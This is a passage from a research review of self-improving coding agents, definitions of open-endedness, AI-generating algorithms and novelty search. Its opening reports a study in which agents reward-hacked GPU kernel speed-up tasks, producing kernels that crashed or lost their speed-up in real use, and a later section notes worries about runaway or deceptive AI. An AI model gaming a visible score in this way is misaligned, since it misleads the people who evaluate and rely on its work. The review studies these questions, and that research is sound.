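The most interesting result is that reward hacking, or gaming the visible score, became less common even though the search never measured it. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. The agents could see how fast a kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernel in training a real model, and counted it as reward hacking if it crashed there or lost more than half of its speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, or from about 21 to about 12 of 38 cases. The human-built agent's rate was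 39%. The final agent's prompts included a reminder that hidden data would decide the score and that robust solutions were preferable. This may have helped, but the experiment doesn't identify which rewrites caused the drop.

Better research agents were not clearly better at improving research agents. When the agent from step 47 took over proposing rewrites, three runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-built agent proposed them. Srikanth and colleagues call this test inconclusive.

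*Dalek* cites a less favourable study by Wang and colleagues. Automatically evolved scaffolds did not consistently beat giving an agent more computation during a task when feedback and computing budgets were equal, and their gains on unseen tasks were limited.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, measured how gains change as the tasks move further from those used in the search. They built their test from six games: two each for planning, reasoning and exploration. In most of them, a program generates each instance from a difficulty level and a random seed, so there are always new ones. They let three methods improve an agent on each game. ACE collects written advice in a playbook, AHE rewrites the prompt, tools and control code, and the third method is hyperagents. Three methods and six games make 18 pairs. The counts below come from their reported scores:

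| What the improved agent faces | Cases with a gain |
|---|---|
| Instances it has already seen | 10 of 18 |
| New instances of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| Another game that tests the same skill | 9 of 18 |
| A game that tests a different skill | 5 of 8 (hyperagents only) |

The first row looks odd because it uses a stricter baseline, the version of the agent that first attempted the instance. That version had often already improved, while the other rows use the agent from before the search.

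Agents can gain abilities that the search didn't select for, but not reliably. Hyperagents that had practised on Combat, a card game, did slightly better on a farming game than those that had practised on the farming game itself. All three methods got better at a version of Minesweeper after practising on Hero, a game about working out hidden rules, but got worse at Hero after practising on Minesweeper. AHE's score on hard tasks in a Minecraft-like game fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.6. Some of the smaller changes are probably due to chance, because two of the games had only five test tasks each.

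Xu and colleagues also had a language model sort the 915 changes that survived to the end of the searches. Most applied only to the game they arose in. Among the hyperagents' changes, 36.5% were more general, compared with 14.2% for ACE and 7.8% for AHE. None of the surviving changes altered the improvement process, although hyperagents could change it.

### A fixed rule with a growing challenge

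The critics' argument that the loop must stop works only if the set of tasks is finite. A fixed scoring rule isn't enough. In Go, for example, the rule for winning never changes. A program that trained against a single fixed opponent would learn nothing more from its results once it won every game. In self-play, the program plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. It keeps losing about half of its games however strong it becomes, and it can still learn from each result.

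Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that programs trained by self-play reached superhuman strength in Go and chess while the learning algorithm stayed as people had designed it. People also chose the goal in advance, so a human-chosen objective can leave room for a great deal of progress, provided the challenge grows with the learner.

Go is an unusually convenient case because its rules determine the winner without anyone's judgement, and each player gives the other new problems to solve. But the resulting program is only good at Go. Software has no comparable rule for ranking any two coding agents in general. Tests can check a particular program, but someone or something still has to create harder tasks and the tests for them.

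A task generator is one possible source of new tasks. Xu and colleagues tried four ways of choosing practice instances for hyperagents. On Combat, the starting agent scored 0.597 on new medium instances and 0.233 on hard ones. Practising repeatedly on one medium instance raised these scores to 0.772 and 0.507, while practising on a fresh medium instance each time raised them to 1.433 and 1.314. Instances of increasing difficulty did slightly worse than fresh medium ones, at 1.332 and 1.080. On Hero, all the scores were low and the order was different, and repeating one instance did slightly better than using fresh ones on medium tasks. These are single scores from two games, so they aren't conclusive, but the Combat result suggests that variety can matter more than difficulty.

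A generator can supply any number of instances, but people still decide what kind of task it generates. In the farming game, difficulty level d gives the player 2d + 2 kinds of crop, 4d + 4 plots of land and 4d + 4 days. Level 1 has four crops and eight plots, and level 5 has 12 crops and 24 plots. Higher levels would make the farm larger still, but the agent's task would still be to plan how to spend its money on crops whose prices it knows in advance.

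## What open-endedness means, and the proposal for AI-generating algorithms

A program could keep enlarging the farm in that game forever, but few people would call the result open-ended, because anyone who knows the formula for crops and plots can work out how big the farm will be at level 1,000, even though nobody has played that far. Since the 1990s, researchers in artificial life, who build simulated worlds in which programs evolve, have tried to say what separates this kind of endless output from the kind that biological evolution and human science produce.

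### A definition based on prediction

Several later papers have adopted the definition that Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind gave in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. It involves a system, which produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, and an observer, who watches them appear. An artifact can be anything, such as a program, a strategy for playing Go or a scientific paper. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer uses a statistical model to predict a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far off the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average of that loss over whatever is random in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if the sequence meets two conditions:

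- *Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- *Learnability:* for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty requires that, for an observer who stops learning at time t, every future artifact is eventually followed by a more surprising one. Learnability requires that observers predict an artifact better the more they have seen of what came before it.

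Suppose a system publishes five programs, and the loss is the number of lines the observer gets wrong when guessing a program in advance. The numbers are invented:

| Programs seen so far | Loss on 2nd | Loss on 3rd | Loss on 4th | Loss on 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | – | – | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 4 |

The losses increase along each row, as novelty requires, and decrease down each column, as learnability requires. If the fifth program were unrelated to the first four, its column would be 8, 8, 8, 8 and the sequence would not be learnable. If the system republished the fourth program from then on, the first row would be 4, 5, 7, 7, 7 and so on, and the sequence would not be novel.

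Learnability is a stricter condition than novelty. Novelty doesn't require each artifact to be more surprising than the last, and the surprise can grow by ever smaller steps, as with losses of 7, 7.5, 7.75 and so on, which never reach 8. Learnability allows no exceptions, so a single misleading program that made the observer's next guess worse would break it. Hughes and colleagues also suggest a weaker version of learnability, in which more history only has to be unlikely to increase the loss.

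The observer's choice of loss determines which artifacts are interesting, so the definition has no separate term for interestingness. For example, an observer whose loss ignores variable names can't be surprised by them. The observer must choose the loss without knowing the system, because otherwise they could judge any system open-ended by ignoring its artifacts and inventing better ones.

### Noise, Go, a finished benchmark and science

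A screen of random noise always shows a picture that nobody has seen before, but it is not open-ended because every future frame is, on average, equally hard to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to channels with arbitrary, unrelated kinds of noise, the observer may keep being surprised, but the sequence is not learnable because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The ever-growing farm is learnable, but it stops being novel once the observer has worked out the formula.

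Go is a harder case. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers while it was training. Its successive strategies included moves that experts thought unlikely, and people who studied them played better, but later strategies beat those people too. However, Go has finitely many positions, and so finitely many strategies. One of these must be the hardest to predict, and no later strategy can be more surprising. Once a program plays perfectly, it has no new strategies to show.

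Whether a Darwin Gödel Machine run that nears 100% on its benchmark is still open-ended depends on what counts as an artifact. A benchmark of 200 tasks has only 201 possible scores, so an observer who looks only at scores must eventually stop seeing anything new. The search would keep producing new variants of the agents' code even near the maximum score, so an observer who reads the code could see any number of different programs.

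Those variants probably wouldn't keep surprising a reader, because they all come from a frozen model. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be endlessly novel to an observer who can model that dataset. They allow that it might recombine ideas endlessly if an external measure of validity separated good combinations from bad ones. The benchmark is that measure in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it can barely distinguish between variants that score near 100%. At that point, the code would probably keep changing without getting better at anything.

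Any definition of open-endedness ought to include human science. Hughes and colleagues imagine a student reading papers from another laboratory. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers helps them predict later ones. Science would probably still fail the strict conditions, because an influential mistake can make the next correct result harder to predict. It would meet the weaker version of learnability.

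### Whose surprise, and for how long

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. New aircraft designs might all surprise a mouse, but it can't learn from them. An engineering student would find them both novel and learnable, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. An oracle that knew perfect play in Go and judged strategies by how often they beat its own would never have found AlphaGo's strategies novel. An average player would find them novel early on but later be unable to learn from them.

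Observers also have a limited time horizon. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, and its training favoured the variants it could learn most from. AdA kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training, then its progress began to level off as the tasks and the size of its network became limiting. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about one month. A person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles would also reach a limit, when forgetting earlier articles made later ones harder to follow.

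Hughes and colleagues see this dependence on an observer as a strength, because once the observer is fixed, experiments can test whether a system is open-ended. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a model trained on pictures and text as the observer, in place of a human viewer. The model compares each image from a simulation with earlier ones, and the search looks for simulations in which each new image differs as much as possible from the earlier image most similar to it. This comparison measures novelty but not learnability.

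Choosing an observer also reintroduces a human decision. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies worlds inhabited by language-model agents, objects that most definitions require researchers to name the relevant kinds of things and dimensions in advance, although open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions nobody expected. Hughes and colleagues' requirement to fix the loss beforehand seems open to the same objection. For example, an observer who measures only how fast programs run would not notice when a program first did something altogether different.

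### A looser definition and a stricter one

The definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) requires much less. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something that the observer regards as new. Sigaud and colleagues want to isolate the one property specific to open-endedness, which earlier definitions had combined with others such as autonomy or curiosity.

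A drawback is that trivial processes qualify as open-ended. An agent whose goal is to count to N, for ever larger N, is open-ended for an observer who regards each number as new. It is not open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' definition, because the observer can soon predict every number. Sigaud and colleagues suggest choosing more demanding observers, or requiring the process to keep producing new kinds of goal as well as new goals. A bigger farm would be a new goal of the same kind, while learning to trade with neighbours might be a new kind.

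Since an agent can't be observed forever, they propose plotting the number of new goals over time and extrapolating. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even logarithmically, and not if it levels off at a constant. On a finite run, though, slow growth can look much like levelling off.

Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their definition is that an agent can meet it without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make this objection to both definitions and propose a stricter one. It applies to bandits, environments in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. For each level of average reward, they calculate the minimum information about the environment an agent needs to earn it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards for which this minimum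 keeps growing in proportion to time.

This can't happen with a finite number of actions, because choosing one of 1,024 actions, for example, never takes more than 10 bits of information. The same reasoning seems to apply to a finite benchmark. If it has 200 tasks, and the correct answer to each fits in 10,000 bits, two million bits are enough for a perfect score, and no further information can raise the score.

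A ceiling on the score doesn't by itself prevent open-endedness. Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment resembles an endless row of switches. Each adds an unknown amount to the reward when turned on, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about one in six is worth turning on. An agent can always earn more by learning about more switches. The environment remains open-ended even if the reward is converted to a probability of success, because getting closer to 1 always takes new information. An agent that considers only the first M switches can use at most M bits. It can keep learning if it widens its range on a suitable schedule, but in their design people have to supply that schedule.

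### Does superhuman AI require open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them must be capable of it too.
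3. Its inventions must be both new to people and something people can learn from.
4. Training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to produce this ability.

They conclude that researchers should combine open-ended algorithms with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as language models.

The problem with the first step is that it describes a level of ability, while open-endedness is a process. A Go program whose training has ended can beat every human without ever inventing another move. A collection of equally strong programs, one for each of ten thousand tasks, would arguably be superhuman and still produce nothing new. Defenders can reply that people keep improving and inventing new tasks, so a frozen system would eventually fall behind. How soon it would do so is an empirical question that the definition doesn't answer.

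The second step is an analogy with human history. The analogy may fail because people had to invent knowledge that nobody had yet, while a machine might surpass any individual by combining more existing knowledge than one person can hold. This objection is weaker for tasks at the frontier of a field, where the knowledge needed doesn't exist yet.

Hughes and colleagues largely raise the objection to the third step themselves. If a system's work became too complex for people to follow, the work would no longer be learnable, so the system would no longer be open-ended for human observers, though it might be more capable than ever. They consider such a system unsafe and of little use to people. That is a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't show that one is impossible. Read this way, the third step concerns what superhuman AI ought to be like.

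The fourth step is a claim about efficiency. Hughes and colleagues concede that a dataset containing everything a superhuman AI needs to learn could exist in principle, but they doubt that anyone could collect it beforehand, because people seldom record in full how they made discoveries, and because what is new to an observer depends on what that observer has already seen. However, a model trained on fixed data may learn how to learn from new experience. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that large models increasingly show abilities that researchers previously had to build in with special training methods. Hughes and colleagues also predicted that scaling on passively collected data alone would soon stop producing gains. Later progress is a poor test of this prediction, since AI companies now also train their models extensively by trial and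 error on tasks with checkable answers.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that open-ended intelligence can't consist of optimisation within a fixed way of representing the world. It also argues that no individual physical system can produce unlimited novelty, because every physical system is finite. So either the open-endedness of real systems is limited, or the novelty comes from outside the individual. If that is right, superhuman AI could at most require open-endedness over some finite horizon, or as part of a larger community.

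Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that superhuman AI must be open-ended, not that open-ended systems become superhuman. For example, AlphaGo was open-ended for human observers during training, but it could only play Go.

### Clune's three pillars

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist and one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers, had proposed a broader programme five years before Hughes and colleagues' paper. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two routes to general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as humans. On the manual route, researchers first invent every component that intelligence needs, such as memory, attention and planning, and then work out how to combine them. Clune lists dozens of candidate components and thinks that the second phase might take an effort like the Apollo programme. On the other route, researchers build an AI-generating algorithm, or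 AI-GA, which learns as much as possible of this by itself. It has three pillars:

- *Architectures.* The algorithm searches for the structure of the neural network, which people usually design.
- *Learning algorithms.* It also learns the rules by which the network learns.
- *Environments.* It generates the tasks and training data, in an order that suits the learner.

The self-rewriting agents of 2025 and 2026 fit this scheme loosely. Searching for a better scaffold resembles the first pillar, except that the parts being searched over are prompts and tools. Hyperagents, which can rewrite their own improvement procedure, come closer to the second pillar. Their main experiments do not include the third, because people supplied the tasks. Clune considered that pillar the hardest and least studied.

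Clune's main argument comes from the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program the whole system by hand. They then designed features by hand, such as detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power for the algorithm to learn the features as well, and the fully learned systems performed better and suited more tasks. By 2019, automatically discovered network architectures also held the records on two standard image benchmarks. Clune expected learning to replace hand design in the rest of machine learning too.

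Since then, learned features have replaced handmade ones almost everywhere, but people designed the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models. The history is also weaker evidence about goals than about methods, because people still chose the photographs, the labels and the measure of error. It therefore supports the first two pillars better than the third, where the algorithm has to decide what is worth learning.

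### Generating environments with and without a target

Clune distinguishes two ways to generate environments. In the target-task approach, people choose a task and the algorithm creates training material to prepare a learner for it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues trained a network to produce images that would teach a second network to recognise handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable to humans, but the second network learned four times faster from them than from real digits.

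Clune doubts that this would work for a goal as distant as general intelligence. Even if an IQ test measured the right thing, it would give every bacterium the same score, so a search that started with bacteria couldn't use the scores to choose among them. He prefers an open-ended approach, in which an algorithm keeps generating new challenges along with solutions to them, and general intelligence eventually emerges as one of the solutions. In nature, gazelles created an opportunity for cheetahs, which created one for the microorganisms that live inside cheetahs. An early system called POET did something similar with obstacle courses for simulated robots.

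The open-ended approach still needs a rule for deciding which environments to keep, and Clune says he doesn't have one. His most promising idea is to reward an environment if learners from earlier environments master it faster than beginners do, which excludes arbitrary challenges. The environment must also be neither too easy nor too hard for learners to make progress, so that it teaches them something. These conditions resemble Hughes and colleagues' learnability and novelty, but they concern an agent's performance rather than an observer's predictions.

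An AI-GA does not have to be open-ended. If its target were to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people it is human in conversation, it could stop once it succeeded. An algorithm that composed new kinds of music forever, on the other hand, would be open-ended without ever producing general AI.

### Evolution as proof that it can work

Clune says that learning as much as possible is the only approach certain to work, because it has worked before. Darwinian evolution, a simple process, produced the human mind without anyone designing it. He grants that evolution needed an unfathomable amount of computation, but bets that researchers can find shortcuts.

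A rough calculation shows how large these shortcuts would have to be. Suppose that 10²⁰ animals with simple nervous systems were alive at any time, and that each performed 10⁵ basic operations per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. A data centre performing 10²¹ operations per second would need about three trillion years to match the total of 10⁴¹ operations, so to finish within one year, the process would have to be about three trillion times more efficient. These inputs are guesses, and the total leaves out the cost of simulating bodies and surroundings. Evolution was also wasteful, since it wasn't directed at intelligence and relied on random mutation, so large savings are plausible, but it is unknown whether they could be this large.

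Choosing the starting conditions is a separate problem. Evolution on Earth had real physics and chemistry and a planet of varied habitats. An AI-GA would have a simplified version, with researchers supplying some of the ingredients, such as neural networks and populations of agents. Nobody knows which features of the original were essential. Clune acknowledges that decades of attempts to evolve open-ended complexity in virtual worlds had produced nothing resembling what happened on Earth.

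Evolution on Earth shows that an open-ended process can produce general intelligence, but it is little evidence of how likely that outcome is. Only beings on a planet where intelligence evolved can ask the question, so they would see one success whether intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. Earth's example therefore doesn't show that an imitation using less computation is likely to succeed.

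Systems built on language models avoid much of the computation by starting from what people have written. Hughes and colleagues see these models as the missing ingredient for open-endedness because they already contain human ideas of what is interesting. Evolution had no such source, so it is a weaker precedent for these systems.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly accepts the aim but disagrees about how to reach it. The Darwin Gödel Machine implements part of Clune's programme. *ROTATE* (2025), which trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, argues that its method meets Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. *TerraLingua* favours the artificial-life route, in which agents shape their own activities without a set objective. It objects that prompting a model to explore builds the researchers' own agenda into the search.

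The doubts concern theory and safety. Zhu and Van Roy see great promise in open-ended systems but find no coherent theory of how an agent should explore an open-ended environment. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness to identify risks. Hughes and colleagues want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness together. They point out that open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective that people could adjust, and are increasingly unpredictable by design.

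Clune had raised similar worries in 2019. An AI-GA is meant to become a runaway process, and the researcher who starts one might not know in advance that this run will take off. The resulting AI's values could also depend on what its virtual world rewards. If researchers copied the ruthless competition of natural evolution because it seemed fastest, they might produce a violent or deceptive intelligence, since those traits would have helped its ancestors win.

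## Searching for novelty instead of progress

In Clune's example of bacteria taking an IQ test, the score gives a search no guidance. A score can also mislead a search by favouring changes that lead away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. You escape by pushing them further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time.

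Novelty search rewards solutions for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of whether they make progress toward the goal. Some of these solutions may be stepping stones, which have little value in themselves but make a better solution reachable.

### How the novelty score works

Novelty search is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a different score. Such an algorithm makes random changes to a population of solutions and lets the highest scorers produce the next generation. Researchers first choose a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a solution does but not how. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the point where the robot stopped. Two robots with quite different neural networks count as the same if they stop in the same place, so there are far fewer behaviours to explore than networks.

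The program also keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a new solution x is its average distance to the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ))

Suppose k = 2, the archive holds robots that stopped at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the goal is at (0, 2). Three new robots have just finished:

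| Robot | Stopping point | Distances to the two nearest behaviours | Novelty | Distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1 and 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (3, 4) | 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| C | (6, 8) | 5 and 7.2 | 6.1 | 8.5 |

A search for progress would build on A, even if a wall separates it from the goal. Novelty search would favour C, which is the furthest away. If the archive accepts every behaviour that scores above 3, then B and C enter it, and the next robot to stop where C did will score only 2.5. (Lehman and Stanley squared the distances, which would not change the ranking here.)

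### The maze and the walking robot

In their maze experiment, dead ends led close to the goal. One search rewarded robots for stopping near the goal and the other for stopping somewhere new. A second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could and could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Its behaviour description was its position at every second. The two searches differed only in what they rewarded:

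| Experiment | Rewarding progress | Rewarding novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, average number of robots tested before one succeeded | 56,334 | 18,274 |
| Harder maze, successful runs | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Harder maze with two outer walls removed, successful runs | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Walking, average distance | 2.88 m | 4.04 m |
| Walking, best distance | 6.8 m | 13.7 m |

Choosing parents at random solved the harder maze in 4 of 40 runs, so selecting them by measured progress worked no better than chance. In the walking task, a search that rewards distance can get stuck on robots that fall a long way forward. More than 40% of those runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search eventually runs out of new ways to fall, and then a robot has to stay on its feet to do anything new.

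When two outer walls were removed, a robot could always find a new place to stop by wandering into empty space, and novelty search lost its advantage. The difference between five successes and two could easily be chance. The method seems to need surroundings that limit the possible behaviours, as walls and gravity do. Lehman and Stanley expect it to struggle with tasks such as pattern classification, which have no such limits, and warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better.

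### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution it has already found. Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different solutions and try to make each one good. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), a self-described preliminary draft, presents one such algorithm, MAP-Elites.

The user picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The program divides the possible combinations of features into cells and places some random designs in them. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, randomly changes a copy of its design, and measures the result. Each new design goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

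A tall, heavy robot therefore never competes with a small, light one. If a map of coding agents used cost as a feature, an agent that solved 30% of its tasks for ten cents each would keep its place even after another agent solved 50% for two dollars each.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained an object. The features were a network's connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, even though that algorithm searched only for the best performer. The ancestors of four of the final networks were often spread across many distant regions of the map, so networks that were only the best of their own kind had led to very different ones.

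Minimal-criterion search replaces the score with a pass mark. Any solution that passes may have descendants, and the search can then favour the most novel of those. Lehman and Stanley take the idea from nature, where every lineage has to reproduce but can do so in many different ways. In the maze without outer walls, the criterion might require a robot to stop inside the original area, which would end the reward for wandering off. A solution that passes can be a stepping stone even if it does badly otherwise. Setting the mark is hard because the search gets no guidance from it if nothing passes at first, or if nearly everything does.

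The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a pass mark of this kind for entry to its archive, but not for choosing parents.

### The case against objectives

Lehman and Stanley conclude that the more ambitious a goal is, the less its early stepping stones resemble it, so a score that measures closeness to the goal is least useful when the goal is most distant. They later developed this idea in the book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Vacuum tubes, for example, came out of work on electric lamps and radio. The first electronic computers depended on them, but anyone who had judged them by how well they computed would have thrown them away.

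*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art all advance without a single fixed goal. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley ask whether merely setting an objective does hidden harm. They ask this partly because of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no target picture in mind.

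The history of technology is weaker evidence than the experiments. Technology as a whole has no fixed goal, but most inventors had one, and some reached ambitious goals by pursuing them directly once the earlier inventions they needed existed, as the Apollo programme did. People also remember the undirected exploration that succeeded and forget the rest.

The argument for novelty search is strongest for goals so distant that nobody can measure progress towards them. It is weaker for a coding benchmark, since an agent that solves 30% of the tasks is probably a good starting point for one that solves 40%. Even there, a higher-scoring agent is sometimes a worse starting point, which is one reason the Darwin Gödel Machine did better when it kept weaker agents. Lehman and Stanley suggest combining the methods, using novelty to find rough solutions and an objective to refine them.

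### Who decides what counts as different

Novelty search still requires someone to choose how to describe behaviour, even though it needs no goal. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this choice biases the search. When they described robots in the harder maze by their distance from the goal instead of their position, robots in quite different places got the same description, and the number of successful runs fell from 39 to 11 out of 40.

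A poor description of behaviour can make the search pointless. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the description records only the direction a robot faces at the end, the robot can produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all depend on the beliefs of whoever chose the description.

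Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that, in the long run, the method behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, the set of all behaviours the description can distinguish. If a maze consisted of 100 equally accessible squares, about 1% of the robots would eventually stop in each. This is still useful because a program can't sample behaviours directly. It can change a network's connections, but it can't predict where the robot will stop. However, the search therefore tends towards evenly covering a space that people defined, which is a kind of goal.

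Wiegand (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, from experiments with a simplified version of novelty search. He argues that the archive has two objectives, to spread over the space and to use its points efficiently. In his runs, the archive stopped covering new ground within 500 generations, although the space was unbounded. His program compared the solutions' raw numbers, not their behaviours, so the result applies more to the archive mechanism than to its practical use.

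Defenders can reply that choosing a space commits people to much less than choosing a goal. The position description doesn't include the goal's location, so the same search could find a robot for almost any other destination in the maze. The details of the description also mattered little, since the search did about as well when Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times per run, or recorded only which of 64 squares it ended in.

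Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues also found that novelty search keeps producing solutions with varied offspring after it has filled the space of behaviours. Over 1,000 generations in a toy problem, a maze and a robot-arm task, they repeatedly tested how varied each solution's offspring would be. Under novelty search, the offspring came to cover much of the space quite evenly, and continued to do so. The researchers suggest that this happens because the emptiest region keeps moving, which favours lineages that can move quickly from one behaviour to another. They expect such lineages to adapt better to new tasks.

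Researchers can also have a program learn the behaviour space, as Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) note in *BR-NS*, although people then choose the data and the learning method. These replies show that a search can work without a fixed destination, but not that it can work without a prior choice of which differences count. A maze robot whose wheel tracks happened to draw a picture would get no credit for the picture, because the description records only where the robot stopped.

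### Novelty in self-rewriting agents

When Ren and colleagues compare how recent coding agents choose what to keep, they mention selection for novelty in only one system, Group-Evolving Agents. (The Darwin Gödel Machine's "novelty bonus" only counts an agent's children.)

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades et al., 2026) describes each agent by a row of ones and zeros showing which test tasks it solved. The distance between two agents is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their rows. If two agents each solve five tasks, four of them the same, the distance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. If they share none, it is 1. An agent's novelty is its average distance to the four most similar agents in the archive, and the program ranks parents by α × √novelty, where α is the agent's score on coding tasks.

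An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.5 × √0.04 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has a novelty of 0.09 ranks higher, with 0.4 × √0.09 = 0.12. But an agent whose only success is one task in 50 that no other agent has solved scores just 0.02 × √1 = 0.02, despite having the greatest possible novelty. Weng and colleagues describe novelty as a "mild bias" and performance as the main criterion.

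In each round, the program takes the two highest-ranked agents as parents and pools their records, which include earlier changes to their code and a failed attempt at a task, with its log and result. Each parent then edits its own code with access to the whole pool, which produces two new agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, an agent learns only from its own line of descent.

Weng and colleagues compared this with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both searches used Claude Haiku 4.5 at first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 later. In a full run, each search produced 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified for about $13,000 and 40 on Polyglot for about $1,500.

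| Benchmark | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine version | Group-Evolving Agents | Leading human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% | 71.8% |
| Polyglot | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% | 52.0% |

The human-designed agents ran on a different model, GPT-5, so the last column reflects differences in model as well as scaffold. The two searches may also have been scored on different SWE-bench tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 of 60 tasks but can't come from the full benchmark of 500, while 71.0% can come from 500 tasks but not from 60. Unless these scores are averages, the 14-point gap between them is less certain than it looks.

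The comparison also can't show what novelty contributed, because the two systems differ both in how they choose parents and in whether agents share experience. Weng and colleagues credit the sharing, and their other evidence is about sharing too. The best agent from the search with sharing drew on 17 earlier agents and combined eight of the nine most useful tool improvements, while the best agent from the other search drew on nine agents and combined five of the improvements. When they planted bugs in agents, groups repaired them in 1.4 rounds on average and single agents in five, which is unsurprising because each group contained a bug-free agent to learn from. An experiment that kept the sharing but ranked parents by score alone would measure the effect of novelty.

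Novelty in this system may help the search score higher on the same benchmark, but it doesn't steer the search towards new goals. A new skill that none of the tasks requires wouldn't change an agent's row of ones and zeros.

This kind of novelty also disappears as agents improve. Two agents that each solve 57 of 60 tasks can be at most about 0.05 apart. Once five agents in the archive solve every task, each has four neighbours at distance zero, so its novelty and rank score are both zero. The program would then go back to rewriting weaker agents, choosing them by which of the same tasks they fail.

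## Using a language model to judge what is interesting

Novelty search requires people to define which differences count, and in a rich enough world almost any definition lets in trivial variants. For example, a kitchen robot could keep laying out the same silverware in slightly different positions forever. Each layout would be new and learnable, but there would be little point in learning it.

Other formulas for interest have similar problems. According to *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), a system that seeks out whatever it has seen least often ends up with even coverage, as novelty search also tends to, and then stops learning. A system that seeks out whatever its predictive model assigns a low probability depends on that model and can get stuck on random noise.

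In *OMNI* (short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"), Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues (2023) proposed asking a language model to judge what is interesting. They reason that people constantly write about what excites or bores them, so a model trained on their text should be able to imitate that judgement even though nobody can write it as a formula. Jenny Zhang, the first author, later led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

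### Learning progress with a filter for boring tasks

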